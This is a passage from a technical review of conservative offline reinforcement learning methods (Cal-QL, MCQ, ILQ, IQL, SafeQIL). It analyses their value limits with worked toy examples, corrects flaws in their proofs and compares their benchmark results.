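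### Limits with a chosen error probability

Hong and colleagues make the degree of pessimism an input to the critic, which learns a separate lower bound for each error probability δ. One version subtracts

α√(log(1/δ)/n(s, a))

from each target, where n(s, a) is the number of times the action appears in that state. With δ = 0.05, the deduction is 1.73α for an action recorded once and 0.17α for one recorded a hundred times. Adding the same amount, instead of subtracting it, gives an upper bound. During fine-tuning, the agent can then choose the action with the highest upper bound from among those whose lower bounds are not too far below the best one.

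The guarantee holds for a table of states and actions and for some sufficiently large α. A designer still has to choose α, so setting δ to 0.05 does not ensure a measured error rate of 5%. Hong and colleagues also could not count actions reliably with neural networks, so their experiments used a CQL-style penalty whose weight depends on how often a state appears in the data.

They tested the method on 17 Atari games with three offline datasets. It scored slightly higher than CQL on two of them (59.1 against 56.9, with overlapping confidence intervals, and 110.1 against 105.7). On the third, which contained early and mostly poor play, it scored 77.8 against 65.8. Most of the gain came from changing δ during play, according to how well the estimates for each δ matched the rewards. With δ fixed, the scores were close to CQL's on all three datasets. Most of the gain therefore depended on experience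 collected after training, which a policy does not have when it is first deployed.

### Returns that came from luck

The gamble from earlier pays 10 one time in ten, so it is worth 1 on average, but a win appears in the data as a return of 10.

Cal-QL can have this problem in continuous tasks. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026) point out in *Rainbow-DemoRL* that no two recorded states are identical in such tasks, so each value of V_β comes from a single trajectory. If that trajectory ended in a win, the limit is 10, and CQL's penalty no longer applies to any action in that state with an estimate below 10. This does not raise the estimates, but it removes the protection against errors between 1 and 10.

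On the kitchen tasks, Nakamoto and colleagues trained a network to predict the recorded returns and used its predictions as the limit instead. Performance barely changed. In principle, such a network averages wins and losses from similar states, which would bring the limit for the gamble down to about 1. The test shows that Cal-QL tolerates some error in the limit, but it did not vary how much luck affected the returns. Averaging fails if the dataset omits the losses. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, kept only episodes that earned at least 90% of the best return seen while training their expert.

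Self-imitation learning responds more strongly to a lucky win because it raises the value estimate and also copies the action. Oh and colleagues report that agents often reached a high score by chance and then learned to repeat it. The luck was largely in which actions the agent chose, and it can choose them again. The outcome of the gamble, however, depends on the environment, so repeating the action does not ensure another win.

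Their settings limit part of the damage. The value loss had a weight of only 0.01 on Atari. If an ordinary squared error with a weight of 1 balanced it, the estimate for the gamble would settle at 1.01. However, training replayed episodes more often when their returns exceeded the estimate, and the policy loss had its full weight, so a rare win could still strongly influence behaviour. On a few games the agent got stuck with a poor policy. Using fewer self-imitation updates or a smaller weight later in training fixed this, though the reported scores came from a single setting for all games.

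The count-based deduction of Hong and colleagues addresses the problem most directly. With α = 5.2 and δ = 0.05, it reduces the lower bound after a single win from 10 to 1. After a hundred plays with the expected ten wins, the deduction is only 0.9. But their neural-network version counts visits to states, not actions, so its penalty's weight is no larger for an action tried once in a familiar state than for one tried often.

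### Work since 2025

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's penalty but calculates the targets from longer stretches of the recorded trajectories. Without the penalty, the critic would learn the value of a mixed policy that follows the demonstrator with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. Suppose the critic again assigns a false 5 to an untried action in s2 and the learned policy always takes it. The ordinary target for s1 is 5.5. With λ = 0.5 the estimate converges to 4.11, and with λ = 0.9 to 2.99, close to the demonstrated 2.71. Because the recorded returns already reduce the overestimate, a mild penalty can be enough.

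Kim and Oh report better results than earlier methods on the D4RL benchmark, less sensitivity to α, and no drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning. Their theorems also guarantee performance at least as good as the behaviour policy's, but the guarantee applies to the mixed policy. The same mixing would lower estimates if the untried action really were worth 5.

*FORCE* (2026) applies Cal-QL to expert demonstrations as the first stage of training robot models that take images and language as input. It adds a term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrated actions, on the grounds that optimising against the critic alone can be unstable with limited data.

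Other recent results are less favourable for Cal-QL. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online RL Subroutines* (2025) found that it learned less effectively offline on simulated locomotion and that its success depended strongly on dataset size. The study attributes this to Cal-QL still being too pessimistic to exploit the few episodes with unusually high returns. This is plausible because V_β reflects the demonstrators' typical performance, not their best. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that Cal-QL can still lose what it learned offline when online training begins.

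Bhatt and colleagues compared ways of using demonstrations on five combinations of robot arm and manipulation task. Among methods that fine-tune a pretrained policy, a variant of CQL learned fastest. Simple imitation followed by training a critic from scratch came a close second, and Cal-QL beat neither. All of them learned more slowly than an online agent that mixed the demonstrations into its training data from the start. Each task had 5,000 to 10,000 high-quality trajectories and frequent rewards, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks with a few dozen demonstrations and a reward only on success.

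*ANCHOR* (2026) describes two newer methods that change how online training begins. One keeps only the pretrained policy and trains a new critic during fine-tuning. The other first collects fresh experience with the pretrained policy held fixed. Both need access to the environment. A system that must act well on recorded data alone cannot correct its critic with new experience, so its offline estimates must still be accurate enough to rank unfamiliar actions.

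## Upper limits from the best recorded action in the same state

The limit of 1.9 on untried actions in s2 comes from the best action recorded in that state. Unlike CQL's penalty, the limit does not lower an action's value merely because the policy takes it more often than the demonstrators did. Mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ) sets an untried action's value equal to such a limit, while Imagination-Limited Q-learning (ILQ) only keeps the value from exceeding it.

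### MCQ: training unseen actions towards the best recorded value

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave unrecorded actions a training target of their own. Recorded actions keep the ordinary backup. For an unrecorded action in state s, the target is

(highest Q(s, a′) among supported actions a′) − δ,

where δ is a small positive number. The untried action in s2 therefore gets a target just under 1.9, whatever value the network would have extrapolated. The recorded action stays slightly ahead, so a policy that takes the highest-valued action takes a recorded one. For a table with known support, Lyu and colleagues prove that this policy earns at least as much as the behaviour policy.

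With continuous actions, a state rarely has more than one recorded action to compare. Lyu and colleagues therefore train a generative model, a conditional variational autoencoder, to produce actions like those in the data for any given state. They draw ten actions from it and use the critic's highest estimate among them as the target. They also found no reliable way to check whether an action lies outside the support, so every action drawn from the current policy gets this target, through a second loss term:

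λ × (error on recorded actions) + (1 − λ) × (error on the policy's actions).

On two locomotion datasets, the critic's estimates collapsed when the weight λ was 0.5 or lower. Lyu and colleagues recommend values from 0.7 up to just below 1, but the settings they chose for individual datasets range from 0.3 to 0.95.

The generative model can also produce actions that nobody took. Let ε bound the distance between its distribution and the true one, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With N sampled actions, the average target then exceeds the critic's best supported estimate by at most

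(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴺ) × r_max/(1 − γ).

Lyu and colleagues say this result shows that no erroneous overestimation will occur, which is too strong. With ε = 0.01, N = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the formula allows an excess of 18.3 when no return can exceed 100. This is a worst case, and they observed no overestimation in their experiments.

A more basic drawback is that the target raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones. If the untried action in s2 ends the task with no reward, its true value is 0, but MCQ trains the critic to output almost 1.9 for it.

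### ILQ: imagining a value, then capping it

Liu and colleagues first estimate what the unrecorded action would bring, and apply the limit only if that estimate is too high. Recorded actions again keep the ordinary backup. For any other action, the target is

min(imagined value, best supported value) + δ.

The imagined value is r̂ + γ × (expected highest Q-value at ŝ′), where a learned model of the environment predicts the reward r̂ and the next state ŝ′. The best supported value is the maximum that MCQ uses. The offset δ is small and can be positive or negative. The table compares the two methods for the untried action in s2, with δ set to zero in both.

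| Untried action in s2 | True value | Imagined value | MCQ target | ILQ target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless, model correct | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Worthless, model wrong | 0 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Valuable, model correct | 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

ILQ improves on MCQ in the first row, where it uses an accurate model to identify a bad action. It treats the other two rows identically, because the cap removes a value of 5 whether or not that value is correct.

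The environment model is a neural network that outputs a Gaussian distribution over the reward and the next state. Liu and colleagues train it to maximize the likelihood of the recorded transitions. ILQ uses it for a single step from a recorded state, which avoids the errors that build up when a model generates whole trajectories. But the model has to predict the results of actions missing from the data, so it extrapolates just as the critic does. The predicted next state may also be unlike those in the data, and ILQ does not limit the critic's estimates there. The cap at the original state limits how much an overestimate of the next state's value can raise the target, but an underestimate enters the target uncorrected.

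ILQ needs a model of the demonstrators' behaviour to find the best supported value. Lyu and colleagues noted that their autoencoder might fit poorly when the data contain several distinct ways of acting. Liu and colleagues use a diffusion model, which can represent more complicated distributions. During training, they add random noise to recorded actions, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action, the state and the noise level. To generate an action, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in a fixed number of steps. ILQ generates M actions this way and uses the critic's highest estimate among them as the limit.

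Liu and colleagues train both models first and then keep them fixed. The critic's loss has the same two-part form as MCQ's, with weight η on recorded actions and 1 − η on actions drawn from the policy. The actor is the same as in ordinary soft actor-critic, with no penalty for departing from the data, so only the critic's values constrain the policy.

### What the limit rules out

When δ is zero or negative, no unrecorded action can rank above the best supported one. Once training has converged in a table, an unrecorded action satisfies

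Q(s, a) = min(imagined value, best supported value) + δ ≤ best supported value.

The highest value in each state therefore belongs to a recorded action, though other actions may tie with it. The values of recorded actions bootstrap from the highest value in the next state, so they are the same as if the unrecorded actions did not exist. This assumes that the algorithm can maximize over all actions, and that every recorded next state either has recorded actions or ends the task.

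ILQ can still outperform every demonstration by recombining them. With the second demonstration from earlier, which earns 3 from s2, ILQ values s1 at 3.7, as Hoppe and Toussaint's graph does. But if the untried action is worth 5, then even with a perfect environment model, ILQ caps its value at 3 and leaves s1 at 3.7, although the true optimum is 5.5.

When values are stored in a table, imagined values therefore also have no effect on the values of recorded actions. Apart from ties, ILQ and MCQ then choose the same actions, so any practical advantage of ILQ must come from how neural networks and actors behave. For example, a network that does not have to fit false values of 1.9 for bad actions may fit the recorded actions better. An actor that proposes a bad action also gets a clearer signal to avoid it.

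IQL approaches the same best supported value without evaluating any unrecorded action. It trains a state value V(s) with a squared error that gives weight ω to recorded actions rated above V(s) and 1 − ω to those rated below. If s2 has two equally common recorded actions worth 1.9 and 3, V(s2) is 2.45 when ω is 0.5, 2.89 when it is 0.9, and 2.99 when it is 0.99. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) states that V(s) approaches the highest supported value as ω approaches 1. MCQ and ILQ must also produce sensible estimates for unrecorded actions, because their actors search all actions for high values.

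Ties are a practical problem for ILQ. Soft actor-critic rewards the policy for randomness, weighted by α, and its ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). In the second row of the table, the recorded action and the worthless one both have an estimate of 1.9, so the policy takes each half the time and earns 0.95 on average from s2. Setting δ to −0.1 breaks the tie, but if α is 0.1, the policy still takes the worthless action 27% of the time.

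### Convergence and the error bound

Liu and colleagues claim that each round of ILQ's updates brings any two value tables closer together by at least a factor of γ. If so, repeated updates would converge to the same solution from any starting point. The proof has a gap because it applies a factor of γ to the limit, which has no such factor. Suppose two tables differ by 1 everywhere and γ is 0.9. One round reduces the difference for recorded actions to 0.9, but the difference for an unrecorded action held at its limit remains 1, because its target copies the old value of a recorded action.

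In the second round, the limit copies recorded values that differ by at most 0.9, and the imagined value also differs by at most 0.9. Two rounds therefore shrink the difference by at least a factor of γ. This guarantees a unique solution and convergence to it, though possibly at half the claimed speed. The result holds for tables with known support, not for neural networks.

Liu and colleagues also bound the distance between ILQ's solution and a reference value. The reference is the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible with supported actions only. For any state and action, the gap is at most

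(ζ_r/√D + ℓε_π + |δ|)/(1 − γ) + γ r_max(|S|ε_P + ζ_P/√D)/(1 − γ)².

Here D grows with the size of the dataset, ζ_r and ζ_P scale the environment model's errors in reward and next state, and |S| is the number of states. The term ε_π is the largest distance between the learned policy's action and the demonstrators', and ε_P is the resulting difference in transition probabilities. The proof reuses the faulty step, but repairing it at most doubles the bound.

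The bound assumes that rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, and that the reward changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance between actions. It also assumes that, with high probability, the environment model's errors shrink in proportion to 1/√D. This last assumption is the hardest to accept because the proof applies it to unrecorded actions, for which a larger dataset need not reduce the error.

The bound is also loose. When γ is 0.99 and r_max is 1, the second term is 9,900 times (|S|ε_P + ζ_P/√D). Any two returns then differ by at most 200, so the bound is uninformative unless the sum in parentheses is below about 0.02. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

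From this result, Liu and colleagues conclude that the errors for recorded and unrecorded actions have bounds of the same order, r_max/(1 − γ)². The actual errors can still differ greatly. In the three-state example with δ = 0, the recorded actions have no error, while an untried action that earns 5 in s2 is underestimated by 3.1.

### The limit is an estimate, not an observed return

ILQ computes the limit from its critics' estimates, not directly from the 1.9 that the demonstrator collected from s2. For each of two critics, it finds the highest estimate among M sampled actions, then takes the lower of the two results. If both critics overestimate the recorded action's value as 3, the limit is also 3.

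Taking the maximum over sampled actions also adds the upward bias described earlier. This bias is probably smaller than the formula for independent errors predicts, because ILQ uses the lower of two critics and a network's errors tend to be similar for similar actions. But sampling too few actions can set the limit too low by missing the best supported action.

A worse failure occurs if the diffusion model generates the untried action, because that action's estimate then helps to set its own limit. Suppose the imagined value is 5 and the critic's estimate for the action is already 5. The limit is then also 5, and with δ = 0 the target stays there. A negative δ corrects the error by lowering the estimate slightly each round until the recorded action sets the limit again. A positive δ can create the error where none existed. With δ = 0.1, an estimate of 1.9 rises to 2.0, the limit rises with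 it, and the next target is 2.1. This continues until the estimate reaches 5.1.

One advantage of using the critic's estimate instead of the best recorded return is that a single lucky win does not set the limit. In the gamble, a critic trained on both wins and losses averages them.

### Benchmark results

Liu and colleagues tested ILQ on D4RL with five random seeds per dataset and averaged the last ten evaluations of each run. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The locomotion data cover three simulated robots and four levels of data quality. The maze data cover three layouts, each with two kinds of reward.

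| Datasets | ILQ | MCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, total of 12 | 920.4 | 873.6 | 729.0 |
| Maze2D, total of 6 | 860.8 | 638.5 | 141.3 |
| Pen, human recordings | 77.3 | 68.5 | 35.2 |

The locomotion totals average to 76.7 for ILQ and 72.8 for MCQ. Over half of the difference comes from two datasets, medium-quality data for the hopping robot and a mixture of medium and expert data for the running robot, HalfCheetah. On the hopping dataset, ILQ scored 92.1 and MCQ scored 78.4, but four other methods in the comparison scored between 95.0 and 102.9.

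ILQ's advantage is larger in the maze tasks. In the largest maze with sparse rewards, ILQ scored 198.5 and MCQ 111.2. A learner does better in mazes by joining parts of different trajectories, which ILQ's limit allows. In the small maze, however, ILQ scored 91.9, while *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports 124.8 for a planner that generates whole trajectories. The planner scored lower than ILQ in the medium maze (117.3 against 163.6) and the large maze (129.2 against 198.5). ILQ's scores in the three mazes have spreads of 24 to 31 points.

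The pen task is the closest of these tests to learning from human demonstrations. ILQ scores 8.8 points higher than MCQ on it, with reported spreads of 7.9 and 6.5. If these are standard deviations across seeds, the lead is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The pen task is also the easiest of the hand tasks for this kind of method. Lyu and colleagues tested MCQ on human recordings of three others (opening a door, hammering a nail and relocating an object), and its highest score on them was 2.3.

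Comparisons between papers add uncertainty. The MCQ scores in ILQ's locomotion and pen comparisons match those that Lyu and colleagues published from four seeds, so the two methods may not have been tuned equally. On a second pen dataset, ILQ's comparison gives IQL a score of 37.3, while *ISEP* (2026) reports 79.5 from running IQL's official code. That gap is several times larger than ILQ's lead over MCQ on the human recordings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) warns that papers sometimes copy baseline scores across different versions of the test environment. ILQ's public repository, *ILQ*, provides the paper's appendix but mentions no code, so checking its results independently would also be difficult.

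### Removing the limit, the imagined value and the offset

Liu and colleagues removed ILQ's components one at a time, using three seeds per experiment. Without the limit, performance dropped sharply on most tasks, and some policies trained on the medium-quality hopping data collapsed completely. But on medium-quality HalfCheetah data, removing the limit improved the score. The medium data come from a policy whose training stopped early, so this result fits the earlier argument that a limit is more likely to reduce return when the demonstrator is mediocre.

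Policies trained under this limit can still outperform the demonstrator. On the same HalfCheetah data, the full method scored 65.7, while direct imitation scored 42.4. Choosing the best of the supported actions in every state can be much better than copying the average one. In continuous tasks, the diffusion model also samples actions near the recorded ones, so the support extends beyond the recorded actions.

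When the imagined value was removed from ILQ, leaving essentially MCQ's target, scores dropped and fluctuated on mixed HalfCheetah data and on medium-quality data for the walking robot. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the uncontrolled bias of training every unseen action towards the maximum. But MCQ scored 91.0 on the same walking data, close to ILQ's 91.5, so its target can work well there. The drop may partly reflect settings chosen for the full ILQ method.

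They also varied δ from −2 to 2 on four datasets. Performance was mostly stable and slightly lower for negative values, but positive values sometimes caused failure on the hopping robot's mixed data. The self-reinforcing limit described above is one possible cause. Another is bootstrapping, which can compound an excess of δ in every state to as much as 100δ when γ is 0.99. Liu and colleagues conclude that δ = 0 is a sound default. They call policies trained with a negative δ safe, but the experiments measured only reward, not constraint violations.

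The weight η needed more careful tuning. Values around 0.9 worked well for medium-quality data and around 0.6 for mixtures with expert data. Giving unrecorded actions too much weight could make the policy fail. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy's actions come closer to the best recorded value when the data include expert behaviour. To choose between these settings, someone with only the recorded data would need to know its quality in advance or test policies in the real environment.

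### Related methods from 2026

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that strengthening CQL's penalty at first keeps more of the policy's actions near the data and improves performance. But too strong a penalty lowers values broadly and shrinks the differences between them, so the penalty that keeps the policy closest to the data may not lead it to the best actions. ILQ's cap compresses values more locally. In a given state, all unrecorded actions with imagined values above the cap get the same target, so the critic has no basis for ranking them.

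*Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adds uncertainty estimates to CQL, so the penalty's strength depends on how uncertain the critic's values are, whereas ILQ's limit stays the same regardless of how uncertain the environment model's prediction is. In *PIQL*, Han, Afifi and Marot add a support constraint to IQL and argue that IQL's fixed ω makes it less adaptable.

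*RankQ* (2026) trains the critic to rank actions correctly and targets policies that continue learning online. In ILQ, δ also controls how actions rank, but only between unrecorded actions and the best supported one.

ISEP goes furthest towards the actions that ILQ's limit excludes, because it expands the support. A parameter controls the trade-off between safety and extrapolation. On human pen recordings, ISEP's two versions scored 80.9 and 82.7 over five seeds, with spreads of about 1 point, compared with 77.3 for ILQ. On the second pen dataset, they scored 84.5 and 85.8, almost the same as ILQ's 85.6. These scores also come from separate papers, so they are weak evidence that expanding the support works better than capping the values of unseen actions.

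## Upper limits taken from the most similar demonstrated state

ILQ limits the values of unrecorded actions using the best supported action in the same state, but the data contain no such action for a state that no demonstrator visited. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, an algorithm that takes the limit from a different state. SafeQIL finds the demonstrated state most similar to the unfamiliar one, the anchor. It then discourages the critic from assigning any action in the unfamiliar state a higher value than that of the demonstrator's action at the anchor.

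### Visible rewards and hidden costs

SafeQIL is designed for a constrained Markov decision process in which the learner observes the rewards but not the constraints or costs. The learner also has recordings of experts performing the task safely. This setting matches situations in which experts follow rules they cannot fully write down. For example, a driver may keep a sensible distance from cyclists without being able to state a formula for it.

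SafeQIL uses resemblance to demonstrated states as a substitute for safety. This substitute is wrong whenever a harmless state is missing from the demonstrations, and the learner receives no cost signal that could reveal the mistake. SafeQIL does not try to recover the hidden rules themselves, which is the aim of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines that task as inferring the constraints that experts implicitly follow.

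Papadopoulos and Vouros also wanted to avoid judging whole trajectories. An earlier method multiplies the estimated safety of every step, so a single step rated 0.01 limits the trajectory's product to at most 0.01, however well the agent recovers afterwards. A large enough reward can also outweigh several steps rated 0.5. SafeQIL rates each state separately and uses Q-values to account for what follows. In an unfamiliar state, an action that leads back to demonstrated states can then have a higher value than one that leads further away.

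### The discriminator and the safety penalty

The discriminator φ(s) is a small neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It trains on equal numbers of demonstrated states, labelled 1, and states the agent visited, labelled 0. An extra term, the gradient penalty, controls how steeply the output changes between the two groups.

Papadopoulos and Vouros interpret φ(s) as the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrated distribution, but a classifier trained this way learns something slightly different. Without the gradient penalty, its best possible output is

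φ(s) = d(s)/(d(s) + b(s)),

where d(s) and b(s) are the frequencies of the state in the demonstrations and in the agent's own experience. A state that is equally common in both gets 0.5, not 1. If the agent visits a demonstrated state three times as often as the demonstrator did, φ falls to 0.25. Even a perfect imitator would therefore look only half familiar.

The safety penalty is the natural logarithm of φ(s). It is zero when φ is 1 and has no lower limit as φ approaches 0. SafeQIL also uses φ to weight the task reward r against the penalty, which gives an effective reward of

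φ(s) × r + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s).

For a task reward of 1, this is 0.89 when φ is 0.9, 0.15 when φ is 0.5, and −1.97 when φ is 0.1. The penalty depends only on the state, so it is the same for every action in a given state. Actions differ in their task reward and the states they lead to.

### From the anchor to a limit

SafeQIL measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. As written, the paper's formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the selected state as the closest, so they probably mean cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. The published conference version still has this formula. If their code followed it literally,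 the results below would be for limits taken from the least similar states.

The anchor's recording supplies a reward r\*, a next state s′\* and a next action a′\*. The limit is

L = r\* + γQ(s′\*, a′\*),

where Q is the lower of two critics' estimates. If the anchor is s2 in the running example, L is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. This limit applies to every action in the unfamiliar state.

As in ILQ, the limit is an estimate rather than an observed return. But it uses the critic's value for the demonstrator's next action, whereas ILQ takes a maximum over sampled actions. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns 5 to an untried action in s2 but correctly assigns 1.9 to the recorded action. The limit from anchor s1 is still 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71.

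The critic's loss includes

(max(Q, L) − L)²,

which penalises only an excess. An estimate of 5 with a limit of 1.9 adds 3.1² = 9.61 to the loss before weighting, while an estimate of 1 adds nothing.

### How the four loss terms combine

The limit is one of four terms in the critic's loss. The table shows the value towards which each term moves the estimate.

| Term | Data | Weight | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
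| Limit | Agent's experience | 1 − φ | L, if the estimate is higher |
| Unfamiliar-state backup | Agent's experience | 1 − φ | log φ(s) + γQ(s′, policy's next action) |
| Familiar-state backup | Agent's experience | φ | Ordinary soft actor-critic target |
| Demonstration backup | Demonstrations | 1 | r + γQ(s′, recorded next action) |

Apart from soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness, the two backups on the agent's experience have the same minimum as a single squared error with the target

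T = φr + (1 − φ) log φ + γQ(s′, a′).

When T is above the limit, the estimate settles at

L + (T − L)/(2 − φ).

The limit therefore removes at most half of the excess at any one state, and less if the state looks familiar. Suppose an action in an unfamiliar state earns a reward of 1, the critic's estimate of the next state's value is wrongly 5, and the anchor is s2.

| φ | Estimate without the limit | Estimate with a limit of 1.9 |
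|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.39 | 5.07 |
| 0.5 | 4.65 | 3.74 |
| 0.1 | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| 0.05 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

In this example, the limit has the most effect at intermediate values of φ. When φ is 0.05, the safety penalty alone brings the estimate below 1.9. The limit would still matter at this φ if the false value of the next state were much larger. Bootstrapping passes any reduction back to earlier states, so the total effect over a trajectory can exceed the reduction at one state.

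The demonstration backup reproduces the demonstrated values in the three-state example because each target uses the recorded next action. Papadopoulos and Vouros added it after preliminary experiments showed it helped. It also trains the critic on the same state-action pairs that supply the limits.

Their theoretical objective is somewhat different. To make the demonstrated trajectories probable under a policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q), they propose maximising the sum of the demonstrated actions' Q-values. This sum omits the normalising total over all actions in each state. If the recorded action in s2 is rated 1.9 and the untried one 5, the policy takes the recorded action about 4% of the time. Adding 1 to both estimates increases the sum but leaves the 4% unchanged. The limit on unfamiliar states does not correct this, because s2 is familiar. The practical algorithm keeps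 values from rising endlessly by fitting the Q-values of demonstrated actions to ordinary targets instead of maximising their sum.

### What an offline version would lack

The tested algorithm is not strictly offline, because the agent also collects a million steps of its own experience in the simulator. After the first 10,000 steps, which are a warm-up, the discriminator, critics and policy train continually on the demonstrations and the experience collected so far.

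An offline version would have no agent experience to train the discriminator on. A classifier trained only on demonstrated states can fit its data by outputting 1 for every state. Other logged data or a learned model of the environment could supply the negative examples. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest using such a model in future work to plan recoveries more safely.

If every demonstrator stayed on a safe path, the record also contains no transitions from unsafe or unfamiliar states back to safe ones. An online agent discovers these transitions by leaving the path and trying different actions. Offline, a learned model would have to predict them where it has the least data.

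SafeQIL weights its limit by 1 − φ, so the limit does little to prevent overestimates for untried actions in states that look familiar. Online, the agent can correct such an overestimate by trying the action, but an offline version would need another restriction, perhaps a cap like ILQ's. With demonstrations alone, only the demonstration backup would still have data, and that data does not show what other actions would lead to.

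Collecting the extra experience also carries a safety risk, because the agent learns by entering unfamiliar states, some of which violate the hidden constraints. The reported violations were measured after training, so they do not include those committed during the million training steps. Violations during training are acceptable in a simulator but would often rule out the same procedure on a physical system.

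### Are unfamiliar states really worth less?

Papadopoulos and Vouros support the limit with a theorem that, under the effective reward, the true value of an action outside the support is no higher than the lowest value among the closest demonstrated state-action pairs that the agent can reach later. Their training constraint is broader and uses the lowest value anywhere in the support, which in the running example is 1, the value of s3.

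The broader claim is false. Suppose an off-path state returns the agent to s1 on the next step, with a reward of 0. Its value is 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.44, which is below the value of s1 but above those of s2 and s3. The proof is correct that the off-path step earns no more than a demonstrated step, but it leaves out that an agent returning to s1 has more reward ahead of it than one already at s3.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the corrected upper limit on the off-path value is γᵏV, where k is the number of steps until the agent first re-enters the demonstrations and V is the demonstrated value of the state where it re-enters. When chance affects where and when it re-enters, the limit is the average of γᵏV over the possible outcomes. A limit taken from the re-entry state is therefore valid, but the anchor is chosen by similarity and may be a different state. The table shows which limits are valid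 when the agent returns in one step with a reward of 0.

| Re-entry state | Value of off-path state | Anchor s1, limit 2.71 | Anchor s2, limit 1.9 | Anchor s3, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2.44 | Valid | Too low | Too low |
| s2 | 1.71 | Valid | Valid | Too low |
| s3 | 0.9 | Valid | Valid | Valid |

For example, a robot that has slipped off its route near the end may most resemble the robot at s3 but have to go back to s1 to continue. The limit would then be 1 although the state is worth 2.44, so a recoverable state would look worse than it is. Conversely, a state that resembles s1 but allows no return to the route would have a limit of 2.71 and a true value of 0 or less.

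Even the corrected theorem needs strong assumptions. It treats safety as binary, so a state outside the support earns no task reward. An unfamiliar but harmless shortcut with a task reward of 5 is therefore assigned a value of zero, unless it leads back to demonstrated states. The theorem follows partly from how the effective reward is defined, so it does not show that unfamiliar states are worse for the original task.

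The practical algorithm treats safety as a probability, φ, rather than a binary value. With φ = 0.5, a step that earns a task reward of 10 contributes 4.65 to the effective return, more than any demonstrated value in the running example. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the inequality may fail in this setting, so they impose it through the loss instead of assuming that it holds.

The proof also assumes that no policy can do better than the demonstrator from a demonstrated state. If the untried action in s2 really is worth 5, and its reward counts as safe, an off-path state that leads to s2 could be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The demonstrator's value of 1.9 would then be much too low as an upper limit.

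Finally, the theorem requires nonnegative task rewards. Papadopoulos and Vouros treat this as a harmless convention, but several of their trained policies have negative average rewards, so the test tasks do not meet this requirement. If s1 had a demonstrated value of −10, an off-path state that returned to s1 with zero reward would be worth −9, which is above the supposed upper limit even with the correct anchor.

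### Results on four simulated tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments that measure safety costs separately from rewards. PointGoal1 requires navigating around several obstacles, while PointCircle2 has only boundary constraints. In CarButton1 and CarPush2, a vehicle has to interact with objects.

For each task, people controlled the robot by keyboard and recorded 40 trajectories. *Human-Generated Demonstrations for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the released dataset, lists fields for observations, actions and rewards but none for costs. The demonstrators' average cost was zero on every task. Each trained policy ran for 40 evaluation episodes, and the experiment used three random seeds.

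The comparison included SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrations by rewarding the agent for behaviour that a discriminator cannot tell apart from the demonstrated behaviour. It also included ICRL and VICRL, which infer constraints from the demonstrations, and soft actor-critic (SAC) without any constraint, which pursues reward alone. Each cell in the table gives average reward, then average cost.

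| Task | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | Unconstrained SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 7.17 / 44.80 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 27.47 / 49.15 | 11.39 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 11.89 / 33.95 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 24.28 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | −3.81 / 70.11 | 0.14 / 98.15 | −14.12 / 34.65 | 19.49 / 299.27 | 14.11 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | −0.62 / 57.20 | 0.76 / 87.97 | −9.05 / 55.80 | 1.50 / 245.36 | 7.46 / 0 |

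SafeQIL reduced cost compared with unconstrained SAC by 30% on PointGoal1, 93% on PointCircle2 and 77% on each of the other two tasks. Each difference is more than five standard errors, so the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain it. SafeQIL also had a lower average cost than both tested settings of ICRL on all four tasks.

The reductions came with large losses of reward. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL's cost was 30% lower than SAC's, but its reward was 81% lower. The human demonstrators earned about twice SafeQIL's reward on that task without any violations. SafeQIL's average reward was negative on CarButton1 and CarPush2, where the human averages were 14.11 and 7.46. It earned slightly more than the demonstrators only on PointCircle2, where its average cost was still 29.28.

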